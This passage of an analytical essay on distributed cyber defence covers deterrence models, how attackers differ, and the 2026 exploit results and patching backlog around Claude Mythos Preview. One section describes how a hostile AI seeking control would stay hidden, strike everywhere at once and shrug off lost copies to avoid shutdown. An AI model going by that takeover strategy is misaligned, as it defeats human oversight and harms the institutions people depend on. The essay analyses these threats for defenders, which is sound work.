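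By the same arithmetic, a capability jump is very dangerous. If better attackers need only five attempts per layer, the chance that one of them gets through all 15 layers unnoticed rises to about 5%. With a hundred such attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 99%. In this model, distributed defence therefore protects much better against a rise in the number of attackers than against a rise in their skill.

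Two of Lohn's assumptions favour the defender. He assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because the defenders might be listening, but a thousand copies of an AI model under one controller could share everything privately. He also assumes that the defender's records reveal every broken layer. If the defender misses one, the next copy has less work to do. But Lohn also leaves out a benefit for the defender. Repairs made after one attack may stop other attackers who were using the same flaw.

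### Linked traces

Detection works better if defenders combine faint evidence. Suppose an intruder leaves three faint signs in a hospital, one each in its email, its pharmacy system and its scanners. If each sign also appears on 1% of days for innocent reasons, investigating it every time would waste a lot of effort. But if those innocent causes are unrelated, all three signs appear on the same day by coincidence only once in a million days.

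Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds an economic model around this effect. The attacker and the defender both invest in AI, and the attacker can enter in N different places. Bono calculates how much one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a break-in, divided by how much one more unit of the defender's AI lowers it. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. If the defender must spread a fixed monitoring capacity over all the entry points, the ratio before either side has invested is

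R = αN / (δs(1 + γ(N − 1)))

α is the strength of the attacker's AI, δ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, and s is the defender's monitoring capacity. γ measures how much evidence from one entry point helps detection at the others, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help). The table gives R for a defender that would have the advantage if there were only one entry point, where R is 0.5.

| Entry points | No linking (γ = 0) | Half linked (γ = 0.5) | Fully linked (γ = 1) |
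|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without linking, a large hospital loses its advantage because it has so many entry points to watch, but with full linking the number no longer matters. The defender could still lose the advantage later, because the attacker can use AI to learn to evade whatever the defender has installed. Bono notes that linking also cannot stop a compromise at a shared supplier from spreading to its customers, and can only help them detect what the attacker does next.

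Bono then argues that linking can deter complex attacks, which leave traces in several places, and push attackers towards simpler, less powerful ones. Bono assumes that the complex attack crosses at least two entry points, while the simple one uses only one and so leaves nothing to link. The defender's ability to link traces is also assumed not to depend on which attack the attacker chooses. Finally, the complex attack is assumed to be the better choice if the defender links nothing and the worse choice if the defender links all its traces, with its advantage shrinking continuously in between. It follows almost directly from these assumptions that the attacker switches at some level of linking. The result explains how deterrence could work, but it does not show that any real hospital has reached that level.

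Linking evidence from different organisations would reveal campaigns that no single victim could recognise. Bono expects defenders to share too little evidence, because each one that shares gets only a small part of the benefit. He also expects them to spend too much on private protection, some of which just diverts the attacker to a neighbour. His argument is economic and not derived from his model. If he is right, independent defenders need some shared body to collect warnings, but it would not need the power to restrict what anyone may build.

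### The attacker's dilemma

After its 1984 bomb attack on the British prime minister in Brighton, the IRA said it had to be lucky only once, while its targets would have to be lucky always. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. Some now describe the reverse, an attacker's dilemma, in which an intruder must avoid every mistake because the defender needs to notice only one. Supporters of a world with many independent powers hope to create this second situation. They would raise the chance of catching attackers, stop them before they benefit and make the consequences worse for them, so that attacking would be a bad choice even with no single authority enforcing the rules.

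Deterrence of this kind can limit the size of an attack. Suppose a gang gains $10,000 from each hospital, and each attack gives the police a 1% chance of catching the gang and taking all its money. Attacking 100 hospitals brings in $366,000 on average. With 300 hospitals the average falls to $147,000, and with 1,000 it is about $430. The gang does best by stopping at about 100, even if it could break into all 1,000.

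However, a gang in a country that refuses to arrest it may face almost no risk, no matter how many hospitals it attacks. Detection deters attackers only if they know they are likely to be caught. Better detection can also redirect attackers instead of stopping them. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that an attacker with a fixed amount of effort will respond to detection by turning to harm that cannot be undone, because detecting it afterwards does not help.

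### States and saboteurs

Governments attack for different reasons, and cost restrains them less. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to help states much with sophisticated attacks, because states already had all the resources they could need. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that AI would reduce the number of attacks by the most capable espionage groups. This makes sense if spies want secrets from a few organisations, since attacking others would only increase the risk of exposure.

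A state preparing for war has more reason to strike widely. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish profit-seeking criminals, who are limited by costs, from states that break into systems long before they plan to use that access, and from attackers who only want disruption. A state may accept a large loss on every hospital it attacks if closing them all weakens an enemy.

Retaliation restrains a state more than it restrains a criminal, if the victim can tell who attacked. A state may also hold back to avoid harming itself, because a worm like WannaCry does not stop at borders and could close its own hospitals unless the state had quietly protected them first. Bono adds that linked detection is unlikely to make an attacker with very high stakes give up, and that such an attacker would switch to simpler methods against the same target. This still helps the defender if the simpler methods do less damage.

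Saboteurs with no territory or reputation to protect would be the hardest attackers to deter. Before AI, few of them had the skill to attack many targets, so AI that makes attacks easier could matter more for them than for states.

### An AI seeking control

A hostile AI system would want money mainly as a means to something else. It would need to disable the people and institutions that could shut it down, so defeating one hospital or power company at a time would be dangerous for it. It has perhaps the strongest reason of any attacker to stay hidden and then strike everywhere at once.

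A group of AI systems may also be better than a group of people at keeping an attack secret. If a plan needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Copies of one AI model might all keep it secret. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems could come to outnumber us and have more resources, and could then win if they coordinated, even if they were not much more capable than people. Their coordination would still leave traces on the computers they used, which other AI systems could look for.

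Deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose. An AI whose copies are on thousands of machines may not mind losing some of them. One that expects its developer to shut it down may prefer even a 1% chance of success to none. Early attacks are therefore a concern, but the first ones might come from systems too weak to win, which would warn defenders.

Superintelligence makes deterrence harder. To deter an attacker, the victims must be able to survive the first strike, find the attacker and watch the places where it might prepare. Critics argue that a superintelligent attacker could hide factories and copies of itself from its rivals, and invent weapons for which nobody had prepared. Retaliation would then pose little threat to it. As in the dispute over *AI 2027*, much depends on whether the attacker needs weeks or years to build what it has invented.

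Well-behaved AI systems may not stop an attack even if their abilities are similar to the attacker's. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs (AI systems with general abilities like a person's) would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. His reasons are that attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, resources are limited, and the world may need to prevent dangerous systems instead of fighting them afterwards.

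Trust would remain a problem even if the defensive technology were excellent. A hospital manager who cannot tell whether an AI is well-behaved might sensibly refuse to let it rewrite the software of every scanner overnight. An attacking AI needs no permission and can steal money and computing power, while a defending AI has to obey the law. Supporters of distributed defence can answer that obeying the law also brings advantages, such as open access to money, skilled staff and help from governments. A manager who refuses a complete rewrite may also agree to let the AI search for flaws while the manufacturer writes the fixes.

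Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve the problem. He thinks only extreme measures might be enough, and doubts that anyone will carry them out. One is to forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, which would be the strongest form of central control. Another is to rely on a friendly AGI that people could not correct or shut down, which would require its makers to get its goals right the first time. A third is to build a massive defence system after an AI has caused a catastrophe, which would be possible only if enough people and working institutions survived.

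## Claude Mythos Preview and the software flaws of 2026

The objection to distributed defence came close to a real test in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. Critics worry about this kind of jump because one new capability works against designs that have little in common. Anthropic gave the model to selected software makers and did not release it to the public, so the following months also tested how much defenders can do with a head start.

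### A different flaw in each system

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes tests on programs that experts had searched for years. The model found a different flaw in each operating system, so it did not need one that they all shared. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight, and by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit.

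Some defences held up better than others. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing just under $20,000, produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which would let an attacker crash a machine. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit. These programs resemble the strong defenders in the threshold model, which survive a jump that defeats most others.

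Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made it better at writing patches. If they are right, other developers will reach the same ability just by building better models. Buterin's preference for leaving offensive skills out of the training data may then be harder to carry out than it sounds, because a good programmer already has many of the skills of a good hacker.

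### The size of the jump

Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models give very different impressions of how large the jump was. The first two rows of the table come from Carlini and colleagues. The others come from three tests that Cheng, Lucas and colleagues described in May 2026 in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

| Test | Best result by the earlier model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
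| Several hundred attempts on known flaws in Firefox | 2 working exploits (Opus 4.6) | 181 |
| About 7,000 starting points in 1,000 open-source projects | No complete takeovers (Opus 4.6) | 10 |
| 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome | 2 (best rival) | 21 |
| 898 known flaws in widely used software, two hours each | 15 (Opus 4.6) | 157 |
| 12 flawed programs that hold cryptocurrency | About $20 million in simulated thefts (next best) | $35 million |

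Mythos Preview did about 90 times as well as Opus 4.6 on the Firefox test, about ten times as well on the 898 flaws, and less than twice as well as its nearest rival at stealing simulated cryptocurrency. The largest ratios come from tests where the earlier model scored close to zero, so they partly reflect how hard each test was. On the 898 flaws, the success rate rose from about 2% to 17%, but Mythos Preview still failed more than four times out of five, even though the researchers had switched off some of the software's usual protections.

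University researchers built the tests with 41 and 898 flaws, so those results are more credible than Anthropic's internal ones. But Anthropic ran the trials of its own models in both tests. For the 41-flaw test, it gave the results and full transcripts to the test's designers, who verified them.

### From patch to exploit in hours

Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. In the past, defenders usually had weeks before attackers exploited it. WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw in network equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. The security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

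Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI shortens this delay. They gave six Anthropic models 18 recent security fixes for Firefox and measured whether each model could trigger the original flaw and whether it could turn that into a working exploit. Opus 4.5 triggered two of the flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Mythos Preview triggered 14. Opus 4.5 produced no working exploits, Opus 4.8 produced two and Mythos Preview produced eight. Progress looks fairly steady on the first measure and abrupt on the second, as it did in the example of a long attack in which every step must succeed.

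Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Firefox's developers publish their code as they write it, so a fix becomes visible before users can install it. For the flaws in the study, the median wait for an installable fix was 19 days. The first exploit would have been ready 18 days before Firefox released the version containing the fix. Even the most careful user is exposed during such a wait, because there is nothing to install. Mozilla has since moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

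The second set contained 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws they fixed within six hours, for about $2,200. It built eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, while Opus 4.8 built none. Microsoft had judged 14 of the 21 flaws unlikely or less likely to lead to attacks, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

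Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a firm's machines, and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any machine on that schedule had received the update. In the earlier patching model, 85% of machines would still be exposed to an attack 12 hours after the patch.

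A real campaign would take longer, because criminals must also choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. The Firefox test used the browser's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. The study therefore shows that one slow step has become fast, and cheap enough that a small gang could afford it.

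OpenAI has reported a similar result. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working exploits against a standard desktop version of Linux in mid-October, for about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 each. These exploits also work only if the attacker already has some access to the machine. A well-known hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

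### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced the model. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) lists Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft among the 12 companies in the initial agreement. The project soon had about 50 partners, and *Исследователи пытаются понять, сколько уязвимостей обнаружила Claude Mythos* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Хакер, names CrowdStrike as one of them.

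Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that the project's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while preparing Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Oracle, a large maker of business software, moved from quarterly to monthly security updates.

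Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. By 22 May, security researchers, mostly from six independent firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as both real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and 75 of those had been patched.

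Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them, and there were already too few people to handle the reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's public scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker model, Opus 4.7.

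The figures for open-source projects had grown by November, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The table's May totals come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and include flaws of every severity.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
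| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the models added about 15,000 candidates while the outside firms reviewed about 4,500. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At their pace in those months, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all. Some will need no patch, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check. It did so at least partly because some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

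A head start in finding flaws helps a project little if it cannot fix them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker ends up with 25 usable flaws if each side finds 50 out of 100. If the defender patches only an eighth of what it finds, roughly the November rate, the attacker ends up with 47.

Different AI tools also tend to find the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that in May Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason. Reports and enquiries to the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70. Duplicate reports waste maintainers' time, but they also suggest that an attacker with similar tools would find many of the same flaws, which makes it more dangerous to leave them unpatched.

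A patch may also never reach the machines that need it. Chainguard, a software security company that later joined Project Glasswing, describes its own programme in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). It had collected more than 40,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches. Many of the findings affected only old versions of programs, because the developers had already corrected the newest version, sometimes years earlier and without an announcement, so owners of the old versions had no warning. Chainguard sells secure software, so it gains from alarm about insecure software, but its description fits the hospital scanners that only the supplier can update.

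### Doubts about the figures

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and was suspicious of how few flaws anyone had patched. He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that nobody could know this without the missing data.

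Schneier's claim is more plausible for finding flaws than for exploiting them. On the Firefox patches, Mythos Preview triggered only three more flaws than Opus 4.8, but it built four times as many exploits. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. Outside tests also support its claim that Mythos is far better at exploitation, since Mythos Preview was the first model to finish either of AISI's two simulated attacks.

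Anthropic tries to make its hidden findings checkable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text has not changed. A match shows that Anthropic had the report when it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real or important.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared two sets of severity ratings for the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's own evidence from April had shown closer agreement, with its contractors giving exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. The contractors may have rated each flaw by what it could do in principle, while maintainers know whether an attacker could reach it in practice.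 Maintainers also have some reason to play down flaws in their own work.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's own records did not match each other. In September its dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and its detailed ledger only 202. By November the dashboard listed 629 and the ledger 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The magazine asked Anthropic for comment but had received no answer by publication.

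The high rate of confirmed flaws also needs careful interpretation because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). By 6 November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were real but minor.

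VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers actually use, so it benefits from the view that raw counts mean little. Its criticism is still convincing on the number and seriousness of the open-source flaws, but it applies much less to the exploit tests, where a program checked whether each attack had worked.

### Microsoft's record releases

Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. In July 2026 it fixed a record 628 flaws according to TechTarget's *Over 600 CVEs*, or 622 according to IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site BleepingComputer. The monthly average in 2025 was 103. The July record stood until September, when Microsoft fixed 974 flaws, and in October it fixed more than 1,400.

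The counts differ partly because sources include different products. For November, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093 and IT之家 gives 1,235. The difference of 142 is the number of flaws that IT之家 lists for the Edge browser.

Microsoft credits AI for the increase. TechTarget's analyst finds the timing hard to ignore but calls it a correlation, not proof. Not all of the increase should be attributed to Mythos Preview, since Microsoft also has its own AI system for finding flaws.

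Hospital technicians' work has grown much less than the number of flaws, because one patch can fix many. TechTarget calculates that a Microsoft patch fixed about 2.2 flaws on average in 2025 and 9.2 in July 2026. By those figures, the July release contained about 68 patches, compared with about 47 in an average month of 2025. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the industry: reported flaws were up 114% on the whole of 2025, while the number of patches in one large catalogue was up 22%. But each patch a hospital postpones now leaves more flaws open, and one IT director told TechTarget's analyst that his organisation still waits three to six months to install patches.

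Hospitals have a good reason to wait before installing updates, which can cause shared failures. On 12 and 13 November, an outage of Microsoft's online office software affected about 80% of its customers, mainly disrupting email and Teams. Microsoft traced the outage to a mistake in a July update that appeared only under heavier use than the company had tested. Customers who shared no other products lost their email on the same day, as CrowdStrike's customers had lost the use of their computers in 2024.

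### What attackers did

Public records showed no wave of simultaneous failures by early December 2026. Attackers are known to have used only a tiny share of the new flaws. About 95,000 flaws received an official identification number in 2026 up to the November release, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added 217 to its list of flaws known to have been exploited. As of October, only 26 of the year's additions were Microsoft flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), although the company had fixed more than 4,000.

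Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with help from AI in the first half of the year, and that attackers had used 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Project Glasswing accounted for 126 published flaws and one confirmed attack. That number may be low because the flaws were not worth attacking, or because the makers fixed them before anyone could attack.

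Garrity said on an Open Source Security (2026) podcast in August that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. Help Net Security's December forecast, by contrast, has "exploits" up 70% on 2025, but it does not define the word, which might include published attack code that nobody has used against a real target.

Exploited flaws are being attacked sooner after disclosure. In the first half of 2026, half of them had their first confirmed attack within 80 days, compared with 120 days a year earlier. AI may account for a small part of the difference, but both figures are far longer than the 12 hours in Anthropic's laboratory.

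Several incidents in 2026 affected many organisations at once. In July, The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) described a campaign that had targeted more than 1.4 million web addresses through 27 flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the popular website software. It did not attribute the campaign to AI. An AI model could also work through many separate flaws, but these attackers targeted small websites that share a platform and often have nobody maintaining them.

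In November attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, within about a week of its disclosure. CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. OpenSSH runs on an enormous number of machines, but Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in practice the flaw mattered mostly on Alpine, a version of Linux. Debian, Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat, which are all more common on ordinary servers, were unaffected because they combine OpenSSH with different components. Diversity limited the flaw's reach, as its supporters hope, even among products that run the same program.

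An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in the Linux kernel that looked more threatening. A security researcher's scan found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and somebody was already searching the internet for them. Linux's developers had published a fix in mid-October, but two major suppliers, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still preparing theirs on 31 October. By 6 November nobody had reported mass attacks. Hackaday wrote that the flaw might be harder to exploit than its severity rating implied, but warned that such a lull can end in a day.

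### Why a quiet year is weak evidence

The absence of a wave would be much stronger evidence if attackers had been able to use Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted it to approved organisations and later extended access to 150 more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well in some of AISI's tests, but developers add safeguards against hacking to the models they release. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* also reports that a US directive forced Anthropic to disable another of its models, Fable 5, worldwide.

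The restriction makes a quiet 2026 much weaker evidence about how dangerous such a capability is. Suppose a pessimist sees a 90% chance that it causes a wave of failures within months of reaching attackers, and an optimist sees a 10% chance. If attackers certainly had the capability in 2026, a quiet year is nine times as likely on the optimist's view, and an undecided observer should become 90% confident that the optimist is right. If there was only a 20% chance that attackers had it, a quiet year has a probability of 98% on the optimist's view and 82% on the pessimist's, so the observer should be only 54% confident in the optimist.

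The records may also be incomplete. Zero-day attacks can stay hidden for months, and a state that breaks into hospitals to prepare for a war would try to stay hidden for longer. About two thirds of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2026 were in the September, October and November releases, so attackers had less than three months to use most of them before early December. Lists of exploited flaws are also a poor measure of damage because they count flaws and not victims, so Slammer and WannaCry would each have added very little to such a list.

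The number of reported flaws more than doubled, but the number that attackers used does not seem to have grown in proportion. This is the most informative result, and it does not depend on who had Mythos Preview. Each of Microsoft's thousands of fixes gave attackers a clue to a flaw, and skilled people or weaker models could have used some of those clues. Opus 4.8 built exploits for two of the 18 Firefox patches. The result fits Herley's view that criminals ignore most weak targets because attacking them does not pay. It suggests that a shortage of flaws was not holding criminals back in 2026, so a large new supply need not lead to a wave of attacks. The result is less reassuring about states and saboteurs.

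The period of restricted access may end soon. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for the best open-weight model would put the date between August and November 2026. If reporting and patching continue at the pace of the past six months, maintainers will still have thousands of reported flaws to fix when such models become widely available.
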